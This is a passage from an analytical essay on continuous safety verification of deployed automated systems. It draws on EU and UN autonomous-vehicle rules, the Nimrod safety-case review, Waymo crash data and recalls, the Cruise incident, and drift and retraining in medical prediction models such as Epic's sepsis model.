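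The Act comes close to making permission depend on current evidence. A provider with reason to think that its system no longer meets the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. But the provider itself judges whether the system still meets them. If a lapse has hurt nobody, the provider has to tell the authorities only when it concludes that the system presents a risk.

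These duties do not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates under vehicle law. They will probably start late for other high-risk systems. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, and in 2026 ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* listed news that the Omnibus had entered into force.

The UN's driverless-car rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a legal notice from the United Nations (2026). UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote in June 2026.

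The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country can also tell the UN forum that it cannot do so. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027.

Both versions require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, meaning an organised way of finding and controlling risks. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a further duty in the draft to report critical and significant occurrences in service. Similar EU rules for fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to set up a safety management system and report specified data from vehicles in use, according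 to the legal text on EUR-Lex.

The UN rules rely more on management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits an open environment, but it leaves auditors to judge whether a company's thresholds are sensible, with little agreement on what counts as sensible. The UN forum received a guidance document on safety cases and monitoring only in November 2026.

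Regulators are still studying which indicators to use. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of possible safety performance indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, and time to collision scored 0.832. These results are encouraging, but the data came from human drivers and do not show that a fleet's average following distance would reveal a dangerous software update.

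UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers more of the sequence than either set of rules. To conform, a company must maintain the safety case for as long as the product is in use, tie indicators to its claims and have an independent assessor examine the result. The standard also lists many hazards and common mistakes that the argument has to address. But it is voluntary, it does not set the thresholds, and the assessor has no legal power to stop a fleet.

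### When the safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared most of the aircraft's recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that careful work on that safety case would have revealed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot air duct.

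The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as documentation of this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave the defence ministry the impression that it had finished the task. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without properly reading the reports. In November 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought that this should have alerted the three organisations, but it did not lead them to re-examine the safety case.

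The Nimrod Review shows that an organisation can have a hazard list, a safety case and an independent adviser without anyone using them to look for danger. Because it covers a single case, it cannot show how often safety cases fail, and it is easy to see which hazard mattered once investigators know how an aircraft was lost. Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter safety cases, written by people who know the aircraft instead of by outside consultants.

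Continuous verification could make this problem worse by producing more documents. Lee and colleagues list continuous evidence overload among the limitations of dynamic safety cases. If a safety case has 200 monitored claims and each monitor reports daily, a full-time reviewer spending one minute on each reading would need about 30 weeks to check a year's 73,000 readings. Software will therefore have to filter which readings a person sees. The filtering rules become part of the safety argument, because a badly chosen filter can hide a lapse just as a broken monitor can.

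Documents that engineers update by hand soon stop matching the system. DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes safety arguments that teams finish late, update sporadically and eventually leave out of date. DNV proposes updating the argument automatically with every release. This would keep the version numbers correct, but it would not have helped with the Nimrod, where the people responsible had stopped asking whether the claims were true.

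There is little evidence on everyday practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and related controls for AI in use, and found that few demonstrated long-term use in production. One of the studies examined 53,925 open-source software projects and found that developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments far more often than tools for detecting drift. Another looked at 85 projects that used software for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions, and found that they rarely logged the results. Open-source projects may differ from a carmaker's internal software. The reviewers also often disagreed about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a different set.

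### Alarm fatigue and the pressure to keep running

Nirujan and colleagues report that badly tuned monitors can produce so many alarms that engineers ignore them or switch the monitors off. Suppose a company has 100 monitors and each raises one false alarm every three months. That makes about eight false alarms a week. If each takes an engineer two days to investigate, the company needs about three engineers working full-time on false alarms.

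Making each alarm quicker to investigate is better than making the monitors less sensitive, which would delay the detection of real lapses. One method in the review uses a map of causes and effects in the system to trace a change in the data back to its likely source, such as a faulty data feed or a change in the weather. A company could also drop any monitor whose alarm has no planned response, since nobody would act on it.

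Commercial pressure is harder to reduce. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, stopping the fleet to investigate costs $1 million, and ignoring a real lapse causes $50 million of harm. Ignoring an alarm then costs $5 million on average, five times as much as stopping. Yet a manager who ignores every alarm will be right nine times out of ten and may come to look like a good judge of risk.

The company may also bear only part of the cost of the harm. If victims, insurers and public hospitals bear four-fifths of it, ignoring an alarm costs the company only $1 million on average, the same as stopping. Larger legal damages would change this calculation, and so would a rule that takes the decision away from the manager. Public bodies face financial pressure too. The Nimrod Review found that years of cuts and reorganisation had shifted the defence ministry's attention from airworthiness to business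 targets.

### What independent reviewers should decide

Because of these pressures, someone with nothing to lose from a shutdown should have a say. Outsiders may also notice things that insiders take for granted. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case found that the safety case did not properly define the system it covered or classify how critical that system was. Without that information, a reader could not determine how good the evidence needed to be.

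Surveys by DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now owned by Google, point the other way. For its 2019 report, DORA surveyed about 1,000 people who work with software. Organisations that required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, which had slow releases and frequent failures. The researchers found no evidence that more formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. They recommended that colleagues review each other's changes during development, with automated tests to catch faults.

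One plausible explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a release with 5 changes fails about 5% of the time, and one with 50 fails about 39% of the time. The total number of faults is the same, but when the larger release fails, engineers have to search through 50 changes to find the cause.

The finding is only a correlation, and organisations with unreliable software may have introduced outside approval because of their failures. Most respondents also did not work on safety-critical systems. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades a service and needs a repair, such as a quick fix or a return to the old version, so a change that made a car slightly more likely to hit a cyclist would not count until someone noticed the problem.

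The surveys are therefore good evidence against sending every routine change to a distant committee, but only weak evidence against independent safety review. Reviewers would be more useful if they approved the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them in advance, decided whether to lift restrictions, and examined a random sample of closed alarms. Engineers could then release routine updates without waiting for a review. A major redesign, or an update that affects a claim about the risk of killing people, would still justify a review before release.

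Reviewers also have to be independent in practice. QinetiQ was a separate company, but it still did not read the reports. Lee and colleagues envisage government bodies or accredited outside firms checking safety cases, and a shared registry of the verified versions. The registry would let a later reviewer see what an earlier one had accepted. Preventing the operator from choosing or dismissing its own reviewer would help even more.

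### Signs that an organisation acts on its evidence

A company that has never restricted its system may have had no lapses, or it may have ignored them. A reviewer cannot tell which from its dashboards and monitoring plans. The best evidence would be a dated record of costly decisions, such as closing part of a city to its cars because an indicator crossed its threshold, made before anyone was hurt or a regulator intervened. A company could still impose only restrictions that cost it little, so a reviewer should compare this record with the lapses that came to light later.

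If the company usually loosens thresholds just after an alarm and almost never tightens them, it is probably adjusting the test to fit the result. Engineers do sometimes have good reasons to loosen one, such as discovering that a sensor has been counting shadows as strays. Reviewers could also count how many closed alarms come back within six months, because a high share would mean that engineers were closing alarms before fixing the problem.

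Unannounced drills could test the response even in a company with few real alarms. A tester would send the duty manager a realistic alarm on an ordinary working day, and the drill would end only when the cars in one district had stopped taking passengers. The company would lose some revenue and annoy its customers. If it will not accept that for an hour in a drill, it is unlikely to accept it for a week when the alarm is real and the evidence is uncertain.

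## Evidence from driverless cars

A low crash rate for driverless cars could come entirely from good work before release, so evidence for continuous verification has to come from how safety changed after launch. Waymo publishes enough data to examine both whether its cars are safer than human drivers and whether they are becoming safer.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had about 183 crashes that hurt someone. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had more than 1,000 such crashes over the same distance.

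| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo builds the human benchmark from public records:

1. It takes police crash reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
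2. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.
3. It raises the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.
4. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human-driven cars collide, the mileage total includes both, so the count has to include both as well.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's injury rate would still be 74% below it. The fourth step matters because US police reports list about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so dividing crashes by total mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

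An analysis from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years (cited in Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*).

Jang also gives a reason to discount the injury figures. A human-driven car always contains someone who can be hurt, but 52% of the driverless crashes in federal reports involved a car with no passengers. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of driverless-car crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. The share rose to 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. If all of Waymo's crashes injured people as often as the ones with passengers, its injury rate would be roughly 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes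 in which they deploy are also rarer, by 82%.

A second objection is that the average for human drivers includes drunk and reckless ones. Koopman's standard is a careful and competent driver, who is harder to beat. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims to compare Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, which was 86% and 90% fewer than for the newer cars over the same distance.

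The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a separate analysis. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because their software could drive them through a closed freeway construction zone at speed. The company restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix, according to NHTSA. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in late November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Crash rates on surface streets cannot show how dangerous the freeway faults were.

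Waymo does not yet make a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too small. Its total has only now come close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, and that total spans many software versions. For injuries, though, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are much safer than the average human driver on surface streets in these cities.

### Whether the cars are becoming safer

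Waymo published the same statistics for the 170.7 million miles it had driven by December 2025. Subtracting them from the June figures isolates the first half of 2026 for the four cities in both sets. (The December comparison left out Atlanta.)

The published rates are rounded, but multiplying them by the mileage recovers the number of crashes. In Los Angeles, for example, 0.86 injury crashes per million miles over 67.1 million miles comes to 57.7, so the cars must have had 58 injury crashes by June. The same calculation gives 34 by December, so the cars had 24 injury crashes in the 29.2 million miles they added between the two dates.

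| City | Miles by December 2025 | Injury crashes | Rate per million | Miles added by June 2026 | Injury crashes | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 million | 40 | 0.58 | 23.5 million | 12 | 0.51 |
| San Francisco | 53.5 million | 41 | 0.77 | 28.9 million | 14 | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 37.9 million | 34 | 0.90 | 29.2 million | 24 | 0.82 |
| Austin | 10.7 million | 7 | 0.65 | 10.3 million | 4 | 0.39 |
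| All four | 170.7 million | 122 | 0.71 | 92.0 million | 54 | 0.59 |

The rate fell in every city, but the numbers are small. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce an overall difference this large about a quarter of the time. The data are consistent with anything from a 40% fall to a 13% rise.

The added miles also seem to have been easier. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers would have had about 666 injury crashes over the December mileage and 968 over the June mileage in the same four cities. The difference is 302 crashes for the added miles, or 3.28 per million miles, compared with 3.90 for the December mileage. The expected human rate fell by 16%, while Waymo's fell by 18%. Waymo had about 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in both periods.

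This calculation assumes that Waymo did not revise its benchmarks between the two snapshots. Most of the change comes from San Francisco, where the benchmark fell from 7.47 to 6.71. Waymo's cars may have moved into quieter areas, or the company may have corrected its data. If it corrected the benchmark for all the San Francisco miles, the overall reduction would have risen from about 80% to 84%, a difference that could still be due to chance.

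The rate of airbag crashes, by contrast, rose from 0.28 per million miles (48 crashes by December) to 0.33 in the added miles (30 crashes), a change that could also be due to chance. Rounding affects the second decimal place, so calculating from the published rates without first converting them to whole numbers of crashes gives 0.58 for injuries and 0.32 for airbags.

The serious-injury figures imply a total of three crashes by December and the same total by June, when the data included Atlanta. Going more than 100 million miles without another such crash is encouraging, but there was about a 17% chance of that even at the earlier crash rate. Waymo counts a crash in this category only once there is a police report, so some recent crashes may be missing.

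Earlier results give a longer view, although each figure is cumulative and includes the miles before it.

| Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes than the benchmark | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% | – |
| 71.1 million | – | 71% |
| 170.7 million | 82% | 83% |
| 271.3 million | 82% | 82% |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers on injuries has hardly changed since the 7.1-million-mile mark. The airbag figures vary more. Taken at face value, they imply 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, 14 in the next 99.6 million and 30 in the 92 million after that, so the rate would have fallen by about 70% and then more than doubled. Waymo sometimes updates how it counts crashes, which could explain at least part of this.

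### What a flat rate can hide

One possible reason for the flat rate is that other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes, which better software can only partly prevent. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up 88 of the 183. Jang found that in the more serious front-to-rear crashes across all driverless companies, another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind about eight times as often as the driverless car hit the vehicle in front.

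Waymo's expansion makes the trend even harder to interpret. It drove more than 100 million miles in six months, after 171 million in all the years before. New streets bring situations the cars have not encountered, and the benchmark adjusts for only some of the differences. For example, it does not adjust for the time of day.

Waymo's flat injury-crash rate does not show whether checking and repairing the software prevented any crashes. The cars had 54 injury crashes in the added 92 million miles. If engineers had stopped this upkeep, the cars might have had 75 injury crashes, in which case it prevented 21, or they might have had the same 54, in which case it prevented none. Waymo's published record would be identical in both cases.

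Separating the crashes by software version would help. Waymo mostly combines data from different versions, arguing that smaller samples have less statistical power. That is fair, because at the 2026 pace a version in service for one month would have about 17 million miles and 11 injury crashes.

Insurers have the same problem, since they have to price the version on the road now. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in risk and proposes a model that pools the data:

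log(claim rate) = baseline + driving conditions + city + version + (city and version together)

The last term allows a version to do well in Phoenix and badly in San Francisco. The model can estimate a version's effect from all cities at once, but the data are still limited. With 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, a city's own record warranted only 12% to 46% of the weight in estimating its risk, and the rest came from the other cities. The record of a single version in a single city would warrant less.

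### The school-bus fault

The cars can also be dangerous in one situation without changing the average. Waymo has issued recalls for several such faults, including the one described in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The school-bus fault is the best documented.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

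Koopman had correctly suspected that an update caused the problem. The feature was harmless until engineers changed a different part of the software, so tests of the feature from before August were no longer valid, even though the feature itself had not changed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release across its fleet |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case; in Atlanta, a car drives around a stopped bus near children getting off |
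| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report about Atlanta |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school-run times |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

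Waymo's monitoring recorded a case within about a week of the wide release, before anyone had issued a citation. But the fix did not reach every car until eight weeks later, by which time Waymo knew of 12 citations. As with the 737 MAX, the response took longer than the detection. In one incident, according to the school district's letter, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road (WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). Nobody was hurt.

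Restricting the cars would have protected children during those weeks. The Austin district asked Waymo to pause service from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, about eight hours of every school day, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. In 2026, however, Waymo restricted its freeway service before it had a fix. Cost may explain the difference, because the pause in Austin would have taken away much of a day's business.

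### Whether the fix worked

The evidence from Austin is mixed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports five violations after Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and there were two or three more violations after that.

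A later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB found that the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A safety case for the service therefore has to cover the remote assistants as well as the software.

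NHTSA's November 2026 query covers 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported finishing its software fix, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

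The agency's statement is worrying, but it does not show that the fix was useless. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident counts can rise because a system is more dangerous, because people use it more, or because people report more of what they see. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA estimated at the time, that is about 18 million miles. Waymo then drove more than five times as far in the first half of 2026 alone. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, and the cars drove six times as far after it as before, incidents per mile would have fallen by 75%.

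The incident rate should be calculated per stopped school bus the cars met. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the number of those buses. The answer would also settle whether Waymo's cars pass stopped buses more often than human drivers do, which Koopman's comparison could not. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate Waymo's rate.

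Waymo's reply is some evidence of improvement. Police and school districts issued 12 citations in seven weeks in autumn 2025. The fleet is now larger and has received none since March, so its behaviour has probably changed, even allowing for the summer holidays. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone detects it. All 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras, while buses in other districts may be less likely to have them. And if the problem stopped only in March, the fix that Waymo completed in November had not solved it.

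A release gate could have caught this fault with little testing. A few hundred staged encounters with stopped school buses, in simulation or in a car park, would probably have shown the cars driving on too early. Waymo would have needed to run those tests on the August release, even though that release was not meant to change how the cars treated school buses.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

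Most of this evidence comes from reports that the companies write themselves. Self-reporting failed badly at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise soon had video of the whole sequence, but when its staff met regulators, they did not point out the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise investigated and found that staff had tried to play the full video but poor internet connections had interfered.

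California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The cameras had recorded the dangerous manoeuvre, but Cruise left it out when it reported the crash, even though it showed what was wrong with the software. A crash count would have included the crash without revealing the fault. A regulator that relies on monitoring therefore needs direct access to recordings of serious crashes, without waiting for the company to describe them.

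The suspension is also some evidence against the argument that regulators lose their leverage once a service is running, since California stopped this one within 22 days of the crash. But the state may have acted as much because of the apparent concealment as because of the crash, and a company that disclosed everything might have kept its permits longer.

Even accurate reports can be hard to compare. When no human is in the driver's seat, Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "Remote". Jang found that searching the 2021 to 2024 reports for "None" returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. A researcher who relied on that search to find every driverless crash would have missed all of Cruise's.

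### A comparison that would isolate the effect

Waymo already installs updates gradually. It could measure an update's effect by choosing at random which cars receive it first and keeping the others on the old version for a month. Both groups would drive in the same cities, traffic and weather, so any lasting difference between them would come from the software or from chance.

Injury crashes are too rare for most updates to be judged this way. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, half with each version, and the old version has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The fleet would have to drive about 146 million miles, which would take almost nine months, to have an 80% chance of detecting an update that halved the rate. Detecting a 20% reduction would take more than a billion miles, or about five years.

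Comparing versions on more frequent events would be faster. If the old version illegally passed one stopped school bus in 100 and the new version one in 200, about 4,700 encounters for each version would be enough to detect the difference. If the company already knew that the old version was dangerous, it would have to stage the encounters on a closed site.

This experiment would show whether an update helped, but not whether continuous verification helps, because both groups of cars would belong to a company with the same monitors and committees. To test continuous verification, a regulator would have to vary the rule for acting on evidence. It could require cars to automatically stay out of a situation, such as streets with stopped school buses, whenever an indicator for that situation crosses its threshold. The regulator could introduce the rule in different cities at different times,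 in random order, until every city had it. Cities still waiting for the rule would serve as the comparison.

A comparison of five or ten cities would detect only a large effect, so several companies would have to take part. Engineers who found a fault in Austin would also soon fix it in Phoenix, so the comparison should count how many times cars entered the affected situation between the first alarm and the fix. That number can differ between cities even when the fix reaches all of them on the same day.

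## Evidence from medical AI

Hospitals record both the data a model received and what later happened to the patient, so researchers can run an old version and an updated one on the same cases. Waymo's published data do not allow this comparison. In medicine, however, doctors act on a model's predictions, which changes the outcomes that would show whether those predictions were right.

### The Epic sepsis model

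Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

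Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model's discrimination was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.

Epic had reported much better results. Part of the disagreement was about what the model was required to detect, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called that definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

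The case is stronger evidence for local testing before use than for monitoring, although it is often cited as a monitoring failure. The model fit Michigan's patients poorly during the period tested, but the study does not show that it got worse over time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital could have detected the poor fit by running the model silently on its own patients before turning on the alerts.

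Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems.

| Range across the four health systems | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
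| Discrimination | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better in all four systems, but most of its alerts were still false. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

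In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study reported its poor performance.

### How fixed models drift

A model can keep its discrimination but lose its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how this happened to EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The patients had more recorded risk factors, but surgery had become safer. A surgeon who trusted the score in 2011 might have refused to operate on people who would probably have survived.

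In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models during the study. Calibration also slipped first in most of these systems. One of them warned of patients about to deteriorate. Its discrimination was 0.82 before release, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71 as its predictions became too extreme. A hospital that tracked only discrimination would have noticed little in the first six months.

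Missing and late data were more closely associated with this decline than changes in the patients' demographics. For example, laboratory results might not have arrived when the model ran. Engineers can see missing data at once, whereas the outcomes needed to check a prediction took between a day and eight weeks to arrive. The study covered only four systems in one organisation, so it cannot establish that the missing data caused the decline, but counting empty fields takes little effort.

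Drift can also be sudden. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, one sepsis model's alerts rose by 43% and its users temporarily switched it off, as Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) report in *Emerging algorithmic bias*.

Some models hardly drift. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that a Scottish model left unchanged after 2014 still predicted emergency admissions just as well in 2017. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields, but warns that this figure does not predict how many pathology tools will degrade.

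### What updating achieves

The most detailed comparison of update schedules comes from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed five years of emergency visits through a model that predicts how many children will need a bed each day.

| Retraining | Average daily error over five years, in beds |
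|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 2.7 |
| Every six months | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 4.1 |
| Never | 7.7 |

By 2024, when the hospital admitted about 38 children a day, the fixed model was wrong by 10.6 beds a day and the model retrained weekly was off by 1.8. Monthly retraining was statistically no worse than weekly, and each retraining took about five minutes on the hospital's computers.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports less encouraging results from a similar simulation at a general hospital in the same city. Retraining reduced the average error from 7.4 beds to between 4.0 and 4.5, and retraining every three months was no better than every six. The error still grew over the six years. Each retraining used all the earlier records, which may have diluted the effect of recent changes.

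Models that forecast bed demand are easy to update because the hospital soon knows who was admitted and because the forecast is not meant to change anyone's treatment.

Davis and colleagues studied 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They built three models to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days of surgery. Software monitored each model's calibration and adjusted its risk estimates when they drifted. It adjusted the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The updates corrected calibration in all three models but restored accuracy only for readmission.

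They also made that model flag a smaller share of readmitted patients than it had originally. A likely reason is that the alert threshold stayed at 8.8% while readmissions became rarer. If the old model gave a patient a 10% risk and the updated one correctly gives 8%, the patient is no longer flagged, even though the estimate has improved. A hospital that updates a model should therefore choose the threshold again, or it may lose alerts it was relying on.

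Updating a model can also help some groups of patients less than others, even when it improves average performance. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, and updating helped both groups but did not close the gap. The updates also improved calibration more for men than for women, probably because men had 91% of the operations and so made up most of the data used for updating.

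Updating a model less often can work well if the updates are well timed. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes an earlier study of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, monitoring led to one retraining and two smaller adjustments. The monitored model was better calibrated than one left unchanged and one retrained every year.

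Updating improved calibration in all six of these models, although researchers may be more likely to study updating where they expect drift. In *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, the original, retrained and incrementally updated models performed alike in 2023. Resistance rates had barely changed, so the newer data added little. A sensible policy would be to check calibration often, update the model when calibration drifts, and test each update on every main patient group before release. A predetermined change control plan could include all three steps.

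### When a successful alert looks like a failing model

These comparisons become unreliable when a prediction changes a patient's treatment. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and all 100 would have a dangerous event, such as a cardiac arrest, if doctors didn't respond to the alert. The model misses another 50 patients who have an event. The doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 events.

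| | If doctors ignore the alerts | If doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 100 | 60 |
| Events among the other 900 | 50 | 50 |
| Apparent precision (share of flagged patients who have an event) | 100% | 60% |
| Apparent sensitivity (share of events the model flagged) | 67% | 55% |
| Share of unflagged patients who have no event | 94% | 94% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but its apparent precision falls from 100% to 60% because 40 people avoided harm. A sequential test on precision would detect this drop, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the model had deteriorated.

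Retraining on these records could then harm patients. The new model would learn that patients like these have a 60% risk instead of 100%. If that put some of them below the alert threshold, doctors would no longer treat them early and the prevented events would return. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that frequent updates can introduce new biases in this field unless someone evaluates the updates carefully.

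A prediction model can appear more accurate because of the harm it causes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as unlikely to survive, of whom 70 would die even with full treatment. If doctors withhold full treatment from all 100 and 95 die, the model's apparent precision rises from 70% to 95% because 25 patients die needlessly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when this can happen and finds that worse discrimination after deployment may even be a sign of benefit.

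Sepsis alerts may also distort the results by prompting doctors to order a body fluid culture and antibiotics, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered both. This could have inflated the second version's accuracy, although the sepsis rate did not change after the hospitals switched to it.

### Ways to correct for treatment

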